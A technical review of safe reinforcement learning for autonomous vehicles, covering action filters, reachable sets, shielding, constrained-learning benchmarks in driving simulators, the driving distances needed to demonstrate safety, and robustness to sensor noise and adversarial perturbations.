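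For a car approaching a stationary lorry, a suitable $h$ is the gap minus the braking distance, $h=x-v^2/16$, if the car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. Its rate of change is $-v-va/8$, where $a$ is the acceleration. At 20 metres per second with $\alpha=1$, the rule only forbids accelerating when the gap is 45 metres. When the gap is 30 metres, $h$ is 5 and the car must brake at 6 metres per second squared or harder. When the gap is 25 metres, $h$ is 0 and the car must brake at 8, its maximum. Braking at 8 satisfies the rule in every state where $h$ is not negative, so the car always has a safe action.

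If the designer had used the gap alone as $h$, its rate of change would be $-v$, which does not depend on the acceleration, so no action would satisfy the rule close to the lorry.

For many systems, the filter can find the closest permitted action by solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019) combined such a filter with a network that learns to predict the filter's corrections. Krasowski and colleagues report that this method learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning on a pendulum and a car-following task. They also warn that a suitable $h$ is hard to find when obstacles move, and that the work of constructing it can grow exponentially with the size of the state.

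### Keeping an emergency manoeuvre in reserve

Another approach is to calculate everywhere the vehicles could go. A *reachable set* contains every position that a vehicle could occupy at a given time. The filter accepts a plan $p$ if, at every time $k$ until the car has stopped safely,

$$\mathcal{R}_k(p)\cap\mathcal{O}_k=\emptyset$$

where $\mathcal{R}_k(p)$ is the space the car might occupy and $\mathcal{O}_k$ is the space others might occupy. The calculation errs on the large side, so if the sets do not overlap, the vehicles cannot collide.

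These sets grow quickly. Suppose a car in the next lane is travelling at 20 metres per second and might brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3. After one second, its possible positions span 5.5 metres, not counting its own length. After two seconds they span 22 metres, and after three seconds almost 50.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes how a filter can always have a safe plan to fall back on. The robot starts with one, such as staying where it is. At each planning step, the policy proposes a new plan and the filter checks its reachable sets. If they overlap an obstacle, the filter tries to adjust the plan. If that fails, the robot carries out the emergency manoeuvre at the end of its previous plan, which has already passed the check. The method also works with an untrained policy.

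*Model predictive shielding* is simpler. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, combined a learned policy with a backup policy, which for a car could just be to slam on the brakes. At every step, the filter does the following:

1. It simulates one step of the learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates up to $N$ steps of the backup policy.
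3. If the backup policy reaches a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, with no violation on the way, the robot takes the learned action.
4. Otherwise, the robot takes the backup action.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 27.5 metres from a stationary lorry, and the learned policy would keep it at that speed. After 0.1 seconds the gap would be 25.5 metres, and the car would need 25 metres to stop, so the filter allows the action. At the next step, the same action would shrink the gap to 23.5 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the car brakes instead. The learned policy can take over again once braking has made it safe to do so.

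The backup policy can be a neural network, because the filter simulates the policy's actions before relying on it. Recovery RL's recovery policy had no such check, and in several tasks it was in control when most of the violations happened. Bastani proved that the shielded robot is always safe if it starts in a safe resting state, its dynamics are known and deterministic, and it perceives obstacles accurately. Bastani's experiments used a pole balanced on a moving cart. In traffic, the simulation would also have to cover everything other drivers might do while the car brakes, so the filter would need reachable sets or a worst-case assumption like the one in RSS.

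### Zero violations, and in what world?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter like Bastani's on the two-wheeled car robot from Safety-Gymnasium. One task was to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a wall, and the other was to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. With the filter, the robot had no violations during training in any of five runs on either task.

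This result of zero violations was proved as well as measured. The robot is safe once it stops, and the filter lets the learned policy act only after a simulated run that ends in a safe state. The proof holds only if the walls and pillars don't move and the filter can predict what the robot will do. The simulator met both conditions, but real traffic doesn't meet the first because other road users move.

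Oh and colleagues also tried a filter that relied on a learned safety value, much as a safety critic does, instead of a simulated run. It allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended whenever it broke a constraint. Both filters used the same learned fallback policy, so the simulation-based filter had zero violations because it checked the fallback in simulation.

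Krasowski and colleagues also recorded no violations when they tested three kinds of filter on a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Without filters, the same algorithms kept violating the constraints even after they had finished learning. Here too, the simulation met the filters' assumptions, because the researchers drew the test disturbances from the same range they had used to calculate the safe states.

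Studies with more realistic traffic make weaker claims. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a safe-distance rule in CARLA, a driving simulator, to choose between up to 11 networks trained to keep or change lanes. They reported substantially better safety and efficiency than earlier methods in random two-lane traffic. These test results do not rule out a violation, because even with a correct safe distance, the network in charge might brake too late when the gap gets too short. The simulator also gave the car the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so the tests did not include errors in measuring distance.

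Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, calculated guaranteed reachable sets while the car was driving. Their planner searches through possible paths and doesn't use reinforcement learning, but a learned policy could use the same check. The planner cut violations by more than 99% in a racing simulation and drove a physical model car without a crash. A few violations apparently remained in the simulation, which suggests that the guaranteed sets didn't cover everything that happened there.

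Other recent planners use parts of these designs. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) keeps the planned path inside a region calculated from risk while a car joins a main road and changes lanes, so the car is only as safe as the risk calculation is accurate. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) deals with sudden obstacles, where tire grip is often the limit. It treats avoiding the obstacle and keeping the car stable as one problem, because the car could skid while trying to follow a path planned only to miss the obstacle.

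### The cost of assuming the worst

Filters can make a car too cautious to be useful. Krasowski and colleagues note that a car with an overly conservative filter might stand at the side of the road forever. Merging is especially hard, because if a neighboring car's reachable set is 22 metres long after two seconds, there may be no gap that the filter can verify. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly note that a rule allowing a car to change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust their speed would be safe, but would block traffic in most societies.

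Some filters let the car drive more normally by planning for what other drivers are predicted to do instead of the worst they could do. The filter in *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (2019) predicts that surrounding cars will keep their speed and stay in their lanes, and it cancels a lane change if the predicted gap gets too small. The paper described this as guaranteeing safety, but the guarantee fails as soon as another driver brakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) also used predictions as the constraint, in this case for learning to cross intersections. It argued that the idealized models behind formal guarantees do not easily fit the randomness and complexity of real systems.

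Oh and colleagues proved that a *perfect* filter, which blocks every unsafe action and allows every safe one, doesn't reduce the reward a safe policy can eventually earn, because every safe way of behaving is still available. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward while training behind the filter, then the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never breaks a constraint. In their tests, the filtered learners earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the filter with the simulated run also sped up learning, because the robot spent less time on actions that led into the wall.

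The theorem shows that the loss in performance comes from imperfect filters, but perfect ones are rare. Exact methods for finding the largest safe set can't handle more than about six continuous state variables, according to Oh and colleagues, and a car with ten vehicles around it has 44. The theorem also assumes that some states are safe whatever happens next. If surrounding drivers might swerve at any moment, a busy motorway has no such states. The designer therefore has to assume that they won't swerve, and the guarantee holds only if they don't.

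### When the filter runs out of options

A car can end up with no verified action if another driver breaks the assumptions, the road is more slippery than modeled, or the calculation fails. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left action projection with no solution. Projection also tends to leave the system at the edge of what is allowed, so fewer verified actions remain at the next step. The researchers recommend keeping an emergency controller for such cases or reusing the previous solution.

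Some planners avoid the problem by relaxing the constraint. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy to suggest paths to a highway planner, a design they first presented in 2023. The planner can break its collision constraints for a large penalty, so it always finds an answer. This is sensible in an emergency, when the least bad path is better than none, but it means the constraints can't rule out a collision. They reported better safety than either the planner or the learned policy achieved alone, but did not prove one of the conditions that their safety measure needs.

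An emergency stop is a good last resort for a robot in a room, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. Under RSS, the driver behind is usually responsible for that collision. Many guarantees for driving similarly exclude collisions that other road users make unavoidable, although a passenger may still care how often those happen.

### Policies that rely on their filter

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to be safe without it. It might keep trying to accelerate towards the car ahead and leave the filter to brake every time. Oh and colleagues describe earlier studies in which the robot kept switching between the policy's action and the filter's, which wastes time and would be unpleasant in a car.

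A common remedy is to give the policy a small penalty whenever the filter intervenes. In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor tests, this gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and did better on average than learning without a filter. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty, as with a crash penalty, but a bad choice here lowers only the reward, because the filter still blocks the unsafe action.

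Oh and colleagues consider it unnecessary for the policy to have information about the filter, as long as the robot always uses the two together. This is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees nothing about the policy alone. But the car then relies on the filter alone to prevent crashes. If the filter stops working, the policy takes over, and nothing in its training required it to learn to avoid them.

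### A filter needs to know where the other cars are

Every filter also depends on the car's sensors. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a filter can decide whether an action is safe only if the measured state is correct to within known bounds. Extra distance can allow for small errors, but not for sensors that miss the leader altogether. In the RSS example, suppose the car might overestimate the gap by 2 metres and the leader's speed by 1 metre per second. The leader may then stop 2.4 metres sooner than expected, so the car should keep about 48 metres back instead of 43.

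Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed having at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. If each system misses a dangerous object about once in 30,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, both will miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They therefore thought around 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to test the sensors, while testing the whole car directly would take a billion. But the calculation depends on the failures being unrelated, and thick fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

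## How often do these methods crash on driving benchmarks?

Even in simulators, most of these methods crash or leave the road far more often than human drivers do. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested five constrained methods on replayed traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The cars left the road on 12% to 36% of runs, although the routes averaged only about 130 metres. Other studies report collisions on 3% to 5% of runs, but on different tasks. Even a perfect score would leave a lot of doubt about safety, because a benchmark covers a tiny fraction of the distance people drive between fatal crashes.

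### What the simulators count as unsafe

Several of these studies use MetaDrive, a simulator that builds random maps from pieces such as curves, roundabouts and ramps. The car follows markers to its destination and senses its surroundings with simulated laser measurements. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gave each step a safety cost of 1 if the car hit something or was off the road, and 0 otherwise.

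Researchers have argued that a driving policy should keep its total cost as close to zero as possible, because any violation on a road can be catastrophic. General benchmarks tolerate some cost. Safety Gym, for example, allowed 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, that would permit 2.5 seconds of contact with other vehicles in every 100 seconds of driving.

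A limit near zero is also harder to learn from, because violations become rarer as the policy improves. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, consider this the main reason constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations.

Zhang and colleagues compared five methods on MetaDrive with twice the usual traffic, training each for one million steps. The methods were a safety layer, Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method, FAC (feasible actor-critic) and their own method, EPO (exact penalty optimization). FAC learns a different Lagrange multiplier for each state, while EPO applies a fixed penalty to any predicted cost above the limit.

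| Method | Reached the destination | Unsafe steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 73% | 12.9 |
| Recovery RL | 78% | 14.2 |
| Lagrangian | 74% | 9.2 |
| FAC | 68% | 3.3 |
| EPO | 73% | 4.3 |

None of the methods came close to zero unsafe steps. FAC had the lowest cost, but about 1% of its steps were still unsafe. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues used, that rate gives a discounted total cost of about 1, ten times FAC's limit of 0.1.

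Zhang and colleagues thought the safety layer did poorly because its linear model was inaccurate and it predicted only one step ahead. They suspected that Recovery RL did poorly because of errors in its safety critic. But they trained that critic without the recorded violations that Recovery RL's designers used to pretrain it, so the original version might have done better.

They also let episodes continue after a violation, because they found the car couldn't learn to drive well if its first violation ended the episode. The cost therefore counts unsafe steps, not crashes. A cost of 4 could mean four brief collisions or one that lasted four steps. The cost also doesn't depend on how severe the impact is.

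### Arriving is not the same as driving safely

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reported much better results on MetaDrive. Their method, LSTC, uses one Lagrange multiplier to limit the total cost and another to keep the next five states safe, as judged by a learned network. On 20 maps not used in training, the car reached its destination in 91% of runs and averaged 1.31 unsafe steps per run.

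The figures listed for the five SafeRL-Kit methods are almost identical to those Zhang and colleagues had published, so they were probably copied instead of measured in new runs. That makes the comparison less reliable, because small differences in maps or traffic between the two studies could affect the cost.

LSTC was also tested 50 times in each of four difficult situations. A 100% success rate can include collisions. At intersections, LSTC reached its destination every time but averaged 0.64 unsafe steps per run. On sharp left turns, PPO, which has no safety constraint, also arrived every time, with 3.7 unsafe steps per run.

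At roundabouts and intersections, LSTC had a slightly higher cost than EPO. Hu, Chen and colleagues attributed this to LSTC's caution, which led it to collide with other simulated cars while waiting to give way. EPO often left its lane to avoid other vehicles, and it completed only 52% of the sharp left turns.

### Five constrained methods in recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya used recordings of real traffic instead of random maps. They took 5,000 training scenarios and 1,000 test scenarios from each of two datasets, Waymo's and the Boston part of nuPlan. They replayed the scenarios in MetaDrive, with surrounding vehicles that could react to the learning car. The Waymo training scenarios averaged 85 vehicles and 12 pedestrians, while the nuPlan ones averaged 52 vehicles and 22 pedestrians. The nuPlan routes were shorter, at about 90 metres.

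The car received 120 simulated laser distances to obstacles and 12 to the edges of the road, along with its own motion and the next ten points on its route. It controlled its steering and acceleration directly. It was rewarded mostly for progress along the route, with a bonus of 10 for arriving. Each step with a collision carried a penalty of 2, as did each step off the road.

The five methods were CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO with a PID-controlled multiplier (TRPO-PID), an online version of CRPO, and P3O. Each trained for 3.84 million steps, with four runs. Keswani and Bhattacharyya did not state a cost limit, so readers can't tell from the results whether any method met its constraint.

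On the Waymo scenarios, the learners' mean cost per run ranged from 1.15 to 2.61, compared with 0.16 when the simulator replayed the human drivers' recorded paths. The learners reached their destination on 67% to 89% of runs.

TRPO-PID had the lowest mean cost, 1.15, but it also had the lowest success rate and left the road on 36% of runs. It covered only 59% of the route on average, so its cost may be low because it had less time to hit anything. P3O had a higher cost, 1.96, but it left the road on only 12% of runs and reached its destination most often.

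Even 12% is very high for such short trips. The 1,000 test routes total roughly 130 kilometres, so P3O left the road about once per kilometre.

The study doesn't report what share of runs included a collision, and that share is hard to work out from the mean cost. CPO's cost averaged 2.0, with a standard deviation of 6.4, which suggests that a small share of runs accounted for much of the total. In those runs, the car may have stayed off the road or in contact with something for many steps.

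The human drivers' cost of 0.16 is also puzzling. The simulator counted 2% of their trips as leaving the road, or one departure every 6.5 kilometres. Real drivers rarely leave the road, so most of these cases are probably errors in the maps or the replay. If so, the benchmark can't reliably measure off-road rates below about 2%.

### Where predictions of danger helped and where they hurt

Keswani and Bhattacharyya then added SRPL, which gives the policy a prediction of how many steps remain before a violation. They used a horizon of 60 steps. At ten decisions a second, that is more than twice the 25 steps that a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs to stop. The table shows each result without SRPL and then with it.

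| Dataset and method | Mean cost | Reached the destination | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 16% → 21% |
| Waymo, PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 20% → 14% |
| Waymo, TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 36% → 12% |
| Waymo, CRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 22% → 21% |
| Waymo, P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 12% → 9% |
| nuPlan, CPO | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% | 19% → 20% |
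| nuPlan, PPO-Lagrangian | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% | 9% → 21% |
| nuPlan, TRPO-PID | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% | 48% → 20% |
| nuPlan, CRPO | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% | 11% → 15% |
| nuPlan, P3O | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% | 14% → 8% |

SRPL helped most methods on the Waymo scenarios. TRPO-PID improved the most, leaving the road a third as often with almost no change in cost. Results on nuPlan were mixed, and only P3O improved on all three measures in both datasets.

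The worst result was for TRPO-PID on nuPlan, where the mean cost more than doubled, from 2.49 to 5.17, even though the car left the road much less often and reached its destination more often. The extra cost must have come from more collisions, or from collisions or road departures that lasted longer. Perhaps the car had been leaving the road early, and now stayed on it long enough to meet more traffic.

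Adding SRPL lowered CPO's reward on both datasets, although it had raised CPO's reward considerably in Mani and colleagues' earlier tests with a robot hand turning a pen. Keswani and Bhattacharyya think the combination made CPO too conservative in complex traffic. But CPO also left the road more often with SRPL on the Waymo scenarios, which is unexpected if the policy had become more cautious.

PPO-Lagrangian with SRPL has been recommended for safety-critical uses because SRPL consistently lowered its cost. On nuPlan, however, PPO-Lagrangian left the road on 21% of runs with SRPL, compared with 9% without it. The mean cost can fall even as more runs include a violation, because one long collision can add more to the cost than several brief departures from the road. The mean cost alone is therefore not enough for a designer who cares about the number of accidents.

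Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested for statistical significance by comparing results on the same 1,000 scenarios with and without SRPL. They made 20 such comparisons of cost and success, so at their 5% threshold about one would appear significant by chance. A more serious limitation is that each method had only four training runs. The tests show that these networks differed, but new training runs might produce different networks.

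### Predicted risk, with training crashes counted separately

GTR2L, from Hu, Hu and colleagues, limits predicted risk. An ensemble of networks predicts the next state and its safety cost. It uses its first prediction as an input to a second one to account for other drivers' reactions. The risk is a weighted average of the predicted cost (90%) and the uncertainty (10%), each on a scale from 0 to 1. A Lagrange multiplier penalizes the policy when the average risk exceeds 0.5.

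Suppose the predicted cost of pulling out at a junction is 0.5. If the uncertainty is 0.2, the risk is 0.47, which is below the limit. If the uncertainty is 0.8, the risk is 0.53, and the learner has a reason to wait.

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested GTR2L in SUMO, a simulator of urban traffic. The longest route included junctions with and without traffic lights, a roundabout and a stretch of highway. A collision cost 1, as did running a red light. They counted collisions over 2,000 training episodes and tested the final policies separately:

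| Method | Collisions per 100 training episodes | Collision rate in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 28 | 24% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 23 | 17% |
| SMBPO | 23 | 19% |
| FNI-RL | 17 | 12% |
| GTR2L | 14 | 5% |

SMBPO penalizes plans that a learned model predicts will be unsafe, and FNI-RL adds a fear signal as a cost. GTR2L crashed least on this route, both during and after training, but it still had about 284 collisions while learning, about half as many as unconstrained SAC. Its advantage did not hold on an easier task, turning left across light traffic, where it had 73 training collisions and SMBPO had 51.

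The comparison also included a simple rule-based driver that stays in its lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. At two consecutive junctions with traffic lights, its collision rate was 3%, the same as GTR2L's. On the long route it was 32%, so the value of learning depended heavily on the task.

GTR2L also checks actions during testing. If an action's predicted risk is too high, the program adds random noise to the action. The resulting action may not be safer, whereas the action filters described earlier choose a replacement they have verified.

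Hu, Hu and colleagues also compared GTR2L with ten licensed drivers using a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. On a highway where the car ahead might stop suddenly or another might cut in, GTR2L completed significantly more runs without a violation than the drivers. This suggests that a learned policy can react well to the kinds of emergencies it has trained for. It isn't evidence that the policy is safer in ordinary driving, where such emergencies are rare.

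### Fear at the intersection

*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a fear signal to switch between two policies. The program simulates the next few steps and calculates the signal from the predicted chance of a collision and the uncertainty of that prediction. A long-term policy weighs reward against the predicted cost of each action while the signal is weak, but a strong signal switches control to a short-term policy, which brakes at least as hard as the most dangerous nearby vehicle requires.

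At the busiest simulated intersection, 97.1% of Brain-SAD's episodes ended without a collision, compared with 96.7% for the next best method, SafeAuto, which uses a language model and traffic rules. These averages cover three rounds of 150 episodes, so Brain-SAD had 13 collisions and SafeAuto had 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rong and colleagues calculated these rates from the training episodes and did not run a separate test, whereas GTR2L's 5% comes from a final test. The two studies also used different intersections, so the rates are not comparable. FNI-RL appears in both studies. Its collision rate was 12% in the final test on GTR2L's long route and about 6.5% during training at Rong and colleagues' busiest intersection. Neither study shows whether GTR2L or Brain-SAD is safer.

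The limits on the short-term policy's actions had a clearer effect, though the braking requirement contributed little. Rong and colleagues tested the short-term policy alone at a simpler intersection. With all its limits, 93.3% of episodes ended without a collision. Removing only the braking requirement lowered this to 92%, and also removing the limits on the range of steering and acceleration lowered it to 82%. In 450 episodes, these rates correspond to 30, 36 and 81 collisions.

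Brain-SAD also drove with small safety margins. Rong and colleagues measured *time to collision*, the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. At the busiest intersection, Brain-SAD's median was 1.1 seconds, compared with almost 1.6 for the most cautious method. Brain-SAD finished in 28 seconds, while the cautious method took 47. Collision counts don't reflect this difference in margins when neither car hits anything, although the car with less time to react depends more on other drivers behaving as expected.

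### Constrained racing without other cars

Racing alone on a track is a simpler test because the car only has to avoid the boundaries. In *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Racing With Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained policies with two constrained methods in F1TENTH, a simulator for model race cars. They added an action filter that limits the speed command to keep the car from rolling over.

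The policies were then tested on a real one-tenth-scale car without further training. Using the paper's method, the car completed the track without hitting the boundaries, with a top speed of 4 metres per second (about 14 kilometres an hour). The filter protects against rolling over, so the car still relied mainly on its learned policy to avoid the boundaries. The result is encouraging for moving policies out of simulation, but it isn't comparable with the intersection results because the car did not have to predict what anyone else would do.

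### How much would a perfect score prove?

Suppose a future method completed all 1,000 Waymo test scenarios without a crash. If its true crash rate per scenario is $p$ and the scenarios are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

A perfect score would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate of up to about three in every 1,000 scenarios. For a larger number $n$ of runs without a crash, the limit is roughly $3/n$. Scenarios recorded at the same junction are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

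A thousand routes of 130 metres add up to only about 81 miles. If a car drove them all without a crash, by the same reasoning the true rate could still be one crash every 27 miles.

The United States had an estimated 36,640 road deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). The rate was 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. The benchmarks count all collisions, not just fatal ones, so their crash rates are not directly comparable with these death rates. The death rates do show how far a car would have to drive to prove that it kills no more people than human drivers do.

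In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out this distance for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The fatality rate they used was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car was no worse, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. The rate for 2025 gives almost the same answer:

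$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.10\times10^{-8}}\approx 272\text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the lower rate for early 2026, the distance rises to about 294 million miles, because safer human drivers set a higher standard. A simulator could cover it much faster by running the equivalent of the 1,000 Waymo scenarios more than three million times, but the result would apply only to the simulated traffic.

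Showing that a car is *better* than human drivers takes even longer. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths at the 2025 rate, and a car that was 20% safer would cause about 44. A count of 44 typically varies by chance by about 6.6 in either direction, so a difference of 11 is only just large enough for 95% confidence.

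*Automated Driving System Safety* criticizes this kind of calculation for assuming that the number of deaths follows a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection matters for a test with zero to ten fatal crashes, the range for which the paper proposes its own method. It has much less effect on an expected count of 44, where the bell curve is a reasonable approximation.

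Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety. In December 2025, a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list for safety engineers, disputed their starting point. The contributor argued that nobody would develop a car without extensive precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much road testing adds to the confidence engineers already have.

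Suppose engineers think it equally likely that their car's fatality rate is 0.5 or 5 per 100 million miles. If the car then drives 50 million miles without a death, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises from 50% to about 90%. This takes less than a fifth of the distance Kalra and Paddock's method requires. But if the engineers had started with a 10% chance of the lower rate, the same test would raise that chance to just 51%, so they would need good evidence for their initial confidence.

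## Do they stay safe when sensors or traffic differ from training?

Policies that satisfy a constraint in training often violate it when sensor readings or traffic differ from those in training. In one test, random errors in the lidar readings raised a constrained policy's safety cost about fivefold. Training on false readings, or against simulated drivers who behave dangerously, reduces crashes, but the crash rate usually remains too high for real roads.

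A cost limit applies to the average over the conditions in training. Suppose a car averages 0.9 unsafe steps per trip in clear weather and 10.9 in fog, and 1% of its training trips are foggy. Its average in training is 1.0, so it meets a limit of 1. In a week when half the trips are foggy, the same policy averages 5.9.

Adding more safeguards may not protect against sensor errors, because the safeguards usually rely on the same sensors. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 22 metres away, but its lidar measures 27. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so an action filter calculates that it has 2 metres to spare and lets it keep its speed for another tenth of a second. A safety critic would rate the situation as if the gap were 27 metres, and SAVED would look for stored states with that gap. When the car brakes, the lorry is 20 metres away, and the car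 hits it at about 9 metres per second.

### Noise on the lidar

Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the simulated lidar of their Waymo-trained policies and tested them on 500 scenarios at each noise level. The noise was Gaussian, so small errors were much more common than large ones. The simulator scales the lidar's 50-metre range to run from 0 to 1, so a noise level of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of half a metre, and 0.1 to 5 metres.

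Even relatively low noise raised CPO's mean from about one unsafe step per run to more than five (each unsafe step adds 2 to the reported cost). When CPO also received SRPL's prediction of how many steps remained before a violation, it averaged fewer than 1.5 unsafe steps per run at every noise level.

This result is surprising because SRPL calculates its prediction from the same noisy readings. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the prediction makes the policy's actions steadier. They compared actions with and without noise on 100 observations. SRPL reduced the variance by 79.7 percentage points at a noise level of 0.1, but by only 3.5 points at 0.01. Steadier actions may therefore explain less of the benefit when the noise is low.

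Gaussian noise is also an easy test in one respect. If the errors in the 120 lidar distances are independent, they largely cancel out when averaged, leaving an error about eleven times smaller than that of a single reading. Fog or heavy rain can distort many readings in the same direction, which averaging doesn't fix. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they still need to test more realistic sensor faults.

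### From one dataset to the other

They also tested each policy on the dataset it had not trained on. The first number in each table cell is for a policy trained and tested on the same dataset, and the second is for a policy trained on the other dataset. None of these policies used SRPL.

| Method | Mean cost on Waymo | Left the road on Waymo | Mean cost on nuPlan | Left the road on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
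| CPO | 2.00 → 2.12 | 16% → 27% | 3.26 → 2.13 | 19% → 10% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 3.49 | 20% → 24% | 1.57 → 2.85 | 9% → 10% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 2.95 | 36% → 61% | 2.49 → 9.70 | 48% → 27% |
| CRPO | 2.61 → 7.61 | 22% → 16% | 1.56 → 2.50 | 11% → 17% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 2.22 | 12% → 30% | 3.24 → 3.23 | 14% → 10% |

Keswani and Bhattacharyya concluded that policies trained on Waymo transferred better than those trained on nuPlan, probably because Waymo's scenarios are more varied, with more vehicles, longer routes and more intersections. The off-road rates support this. On Waymo scenarios, policies trained on nuPlan left the road on 32% of runs on average, compared with 21% for those trained on Waymo. On nuPlan scenarios, policies trained on Waymo left the road on 15% of runs, compared with 20% for those trained on nuPlan.

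The results for cost are less clear. Averaged over the five methods, transfer raised the cost by 89% on Waymo and 68% on nuPlan. Most of the nuPlan increase comes from TRPO-PID, and without that method the figures would be 80% and 11%. Two datasets are also too few to tell whether variety or something else about the recordings made the difference.

A policy can have a high success rate on unfamiliar data and still be less safe. CRPO trained on nuPlan reached its destination on 90% of Waymo runs, more often than CRPO trained on Waymo, but its safety cost was almost three times as high.

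SRPL lowered the cost in six of the ten transfers. It worked best for CPO transferred from Waymo to nuPlan, where the cost fell from 2.13 to 0.86 and the success rate rose from 79% to 83%. With SRPL, PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost in both directions but reached its destination about 15 percentage points less often.

### Errors that make the policy bolder

Researchers test how much harm small sensor errors can do by choosing the errors deliberately, because random noise rarely produces the most harmful error at the most dangerous moment. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this for constrained policies in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* and found that errors that *raise* the policy's reward are especially harmful.

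Suppose 100 is the highest reward a policy can earn within the cost limit. Any policy that earns 110 must then exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues call such policies *tempting*. If false readings make the best compliant policy behave in a way that earns 110, they must also have pushed it over the limit. Anyone monitoring only the reward would think the car was driving better than usual.

The best compliant policy also has no safety margin, because its cost is exactly at the limit, as in BSPG. Even a very small change can push the cost over the limit.

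Liu and colleagues tested policies trained with the PID Lagrangian method on simulated robots. One task rewarded a car for driving fast down a corridor and counted a violation when it left the corridor or broke a speed limit. With accurate sensor readings, the car averaged 0.16 violations per episode. Small errors in the readings, chosen to raise its reward, increased the average to 184 violations, while the reward rose from 561 to 625. Errors chosen to change the car's actions as much as possible were often less harmful, because a robot that performs badly may stay away from danger.

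### Two defences with conflicting results

As a defence, Liu and colleagues proposed *adversarial training*, in which the policy learns from readings that contain the harmful errors. The errors start small and grow so that the policy doesn't become too timid early in training. In the corridor task, this cut the cost under attack from 184 to almost zero, but the car earned about 10% less reward when its readings were accurate. In a task where the car had to drive in a circle, it lost about 40% of its reward. Training with random errors instead left the cost in the corridor task at 184.

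Another defence penalizes the policy if a small change in its readings causes a large change in its output. Liu and colleagues found this less effective than adversarial training. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the same published policies against a different attack and found the penalty more effective. The table shows the average cost under attack.

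| Defence | Car driving in a circle | Drone flying down a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 66 |
| Adversarial training | 65–67 | 108–210 |
| Training with random errors | 72 | 259 |
| Penalty for changed outputs (best version) | 0.8 | 0 |

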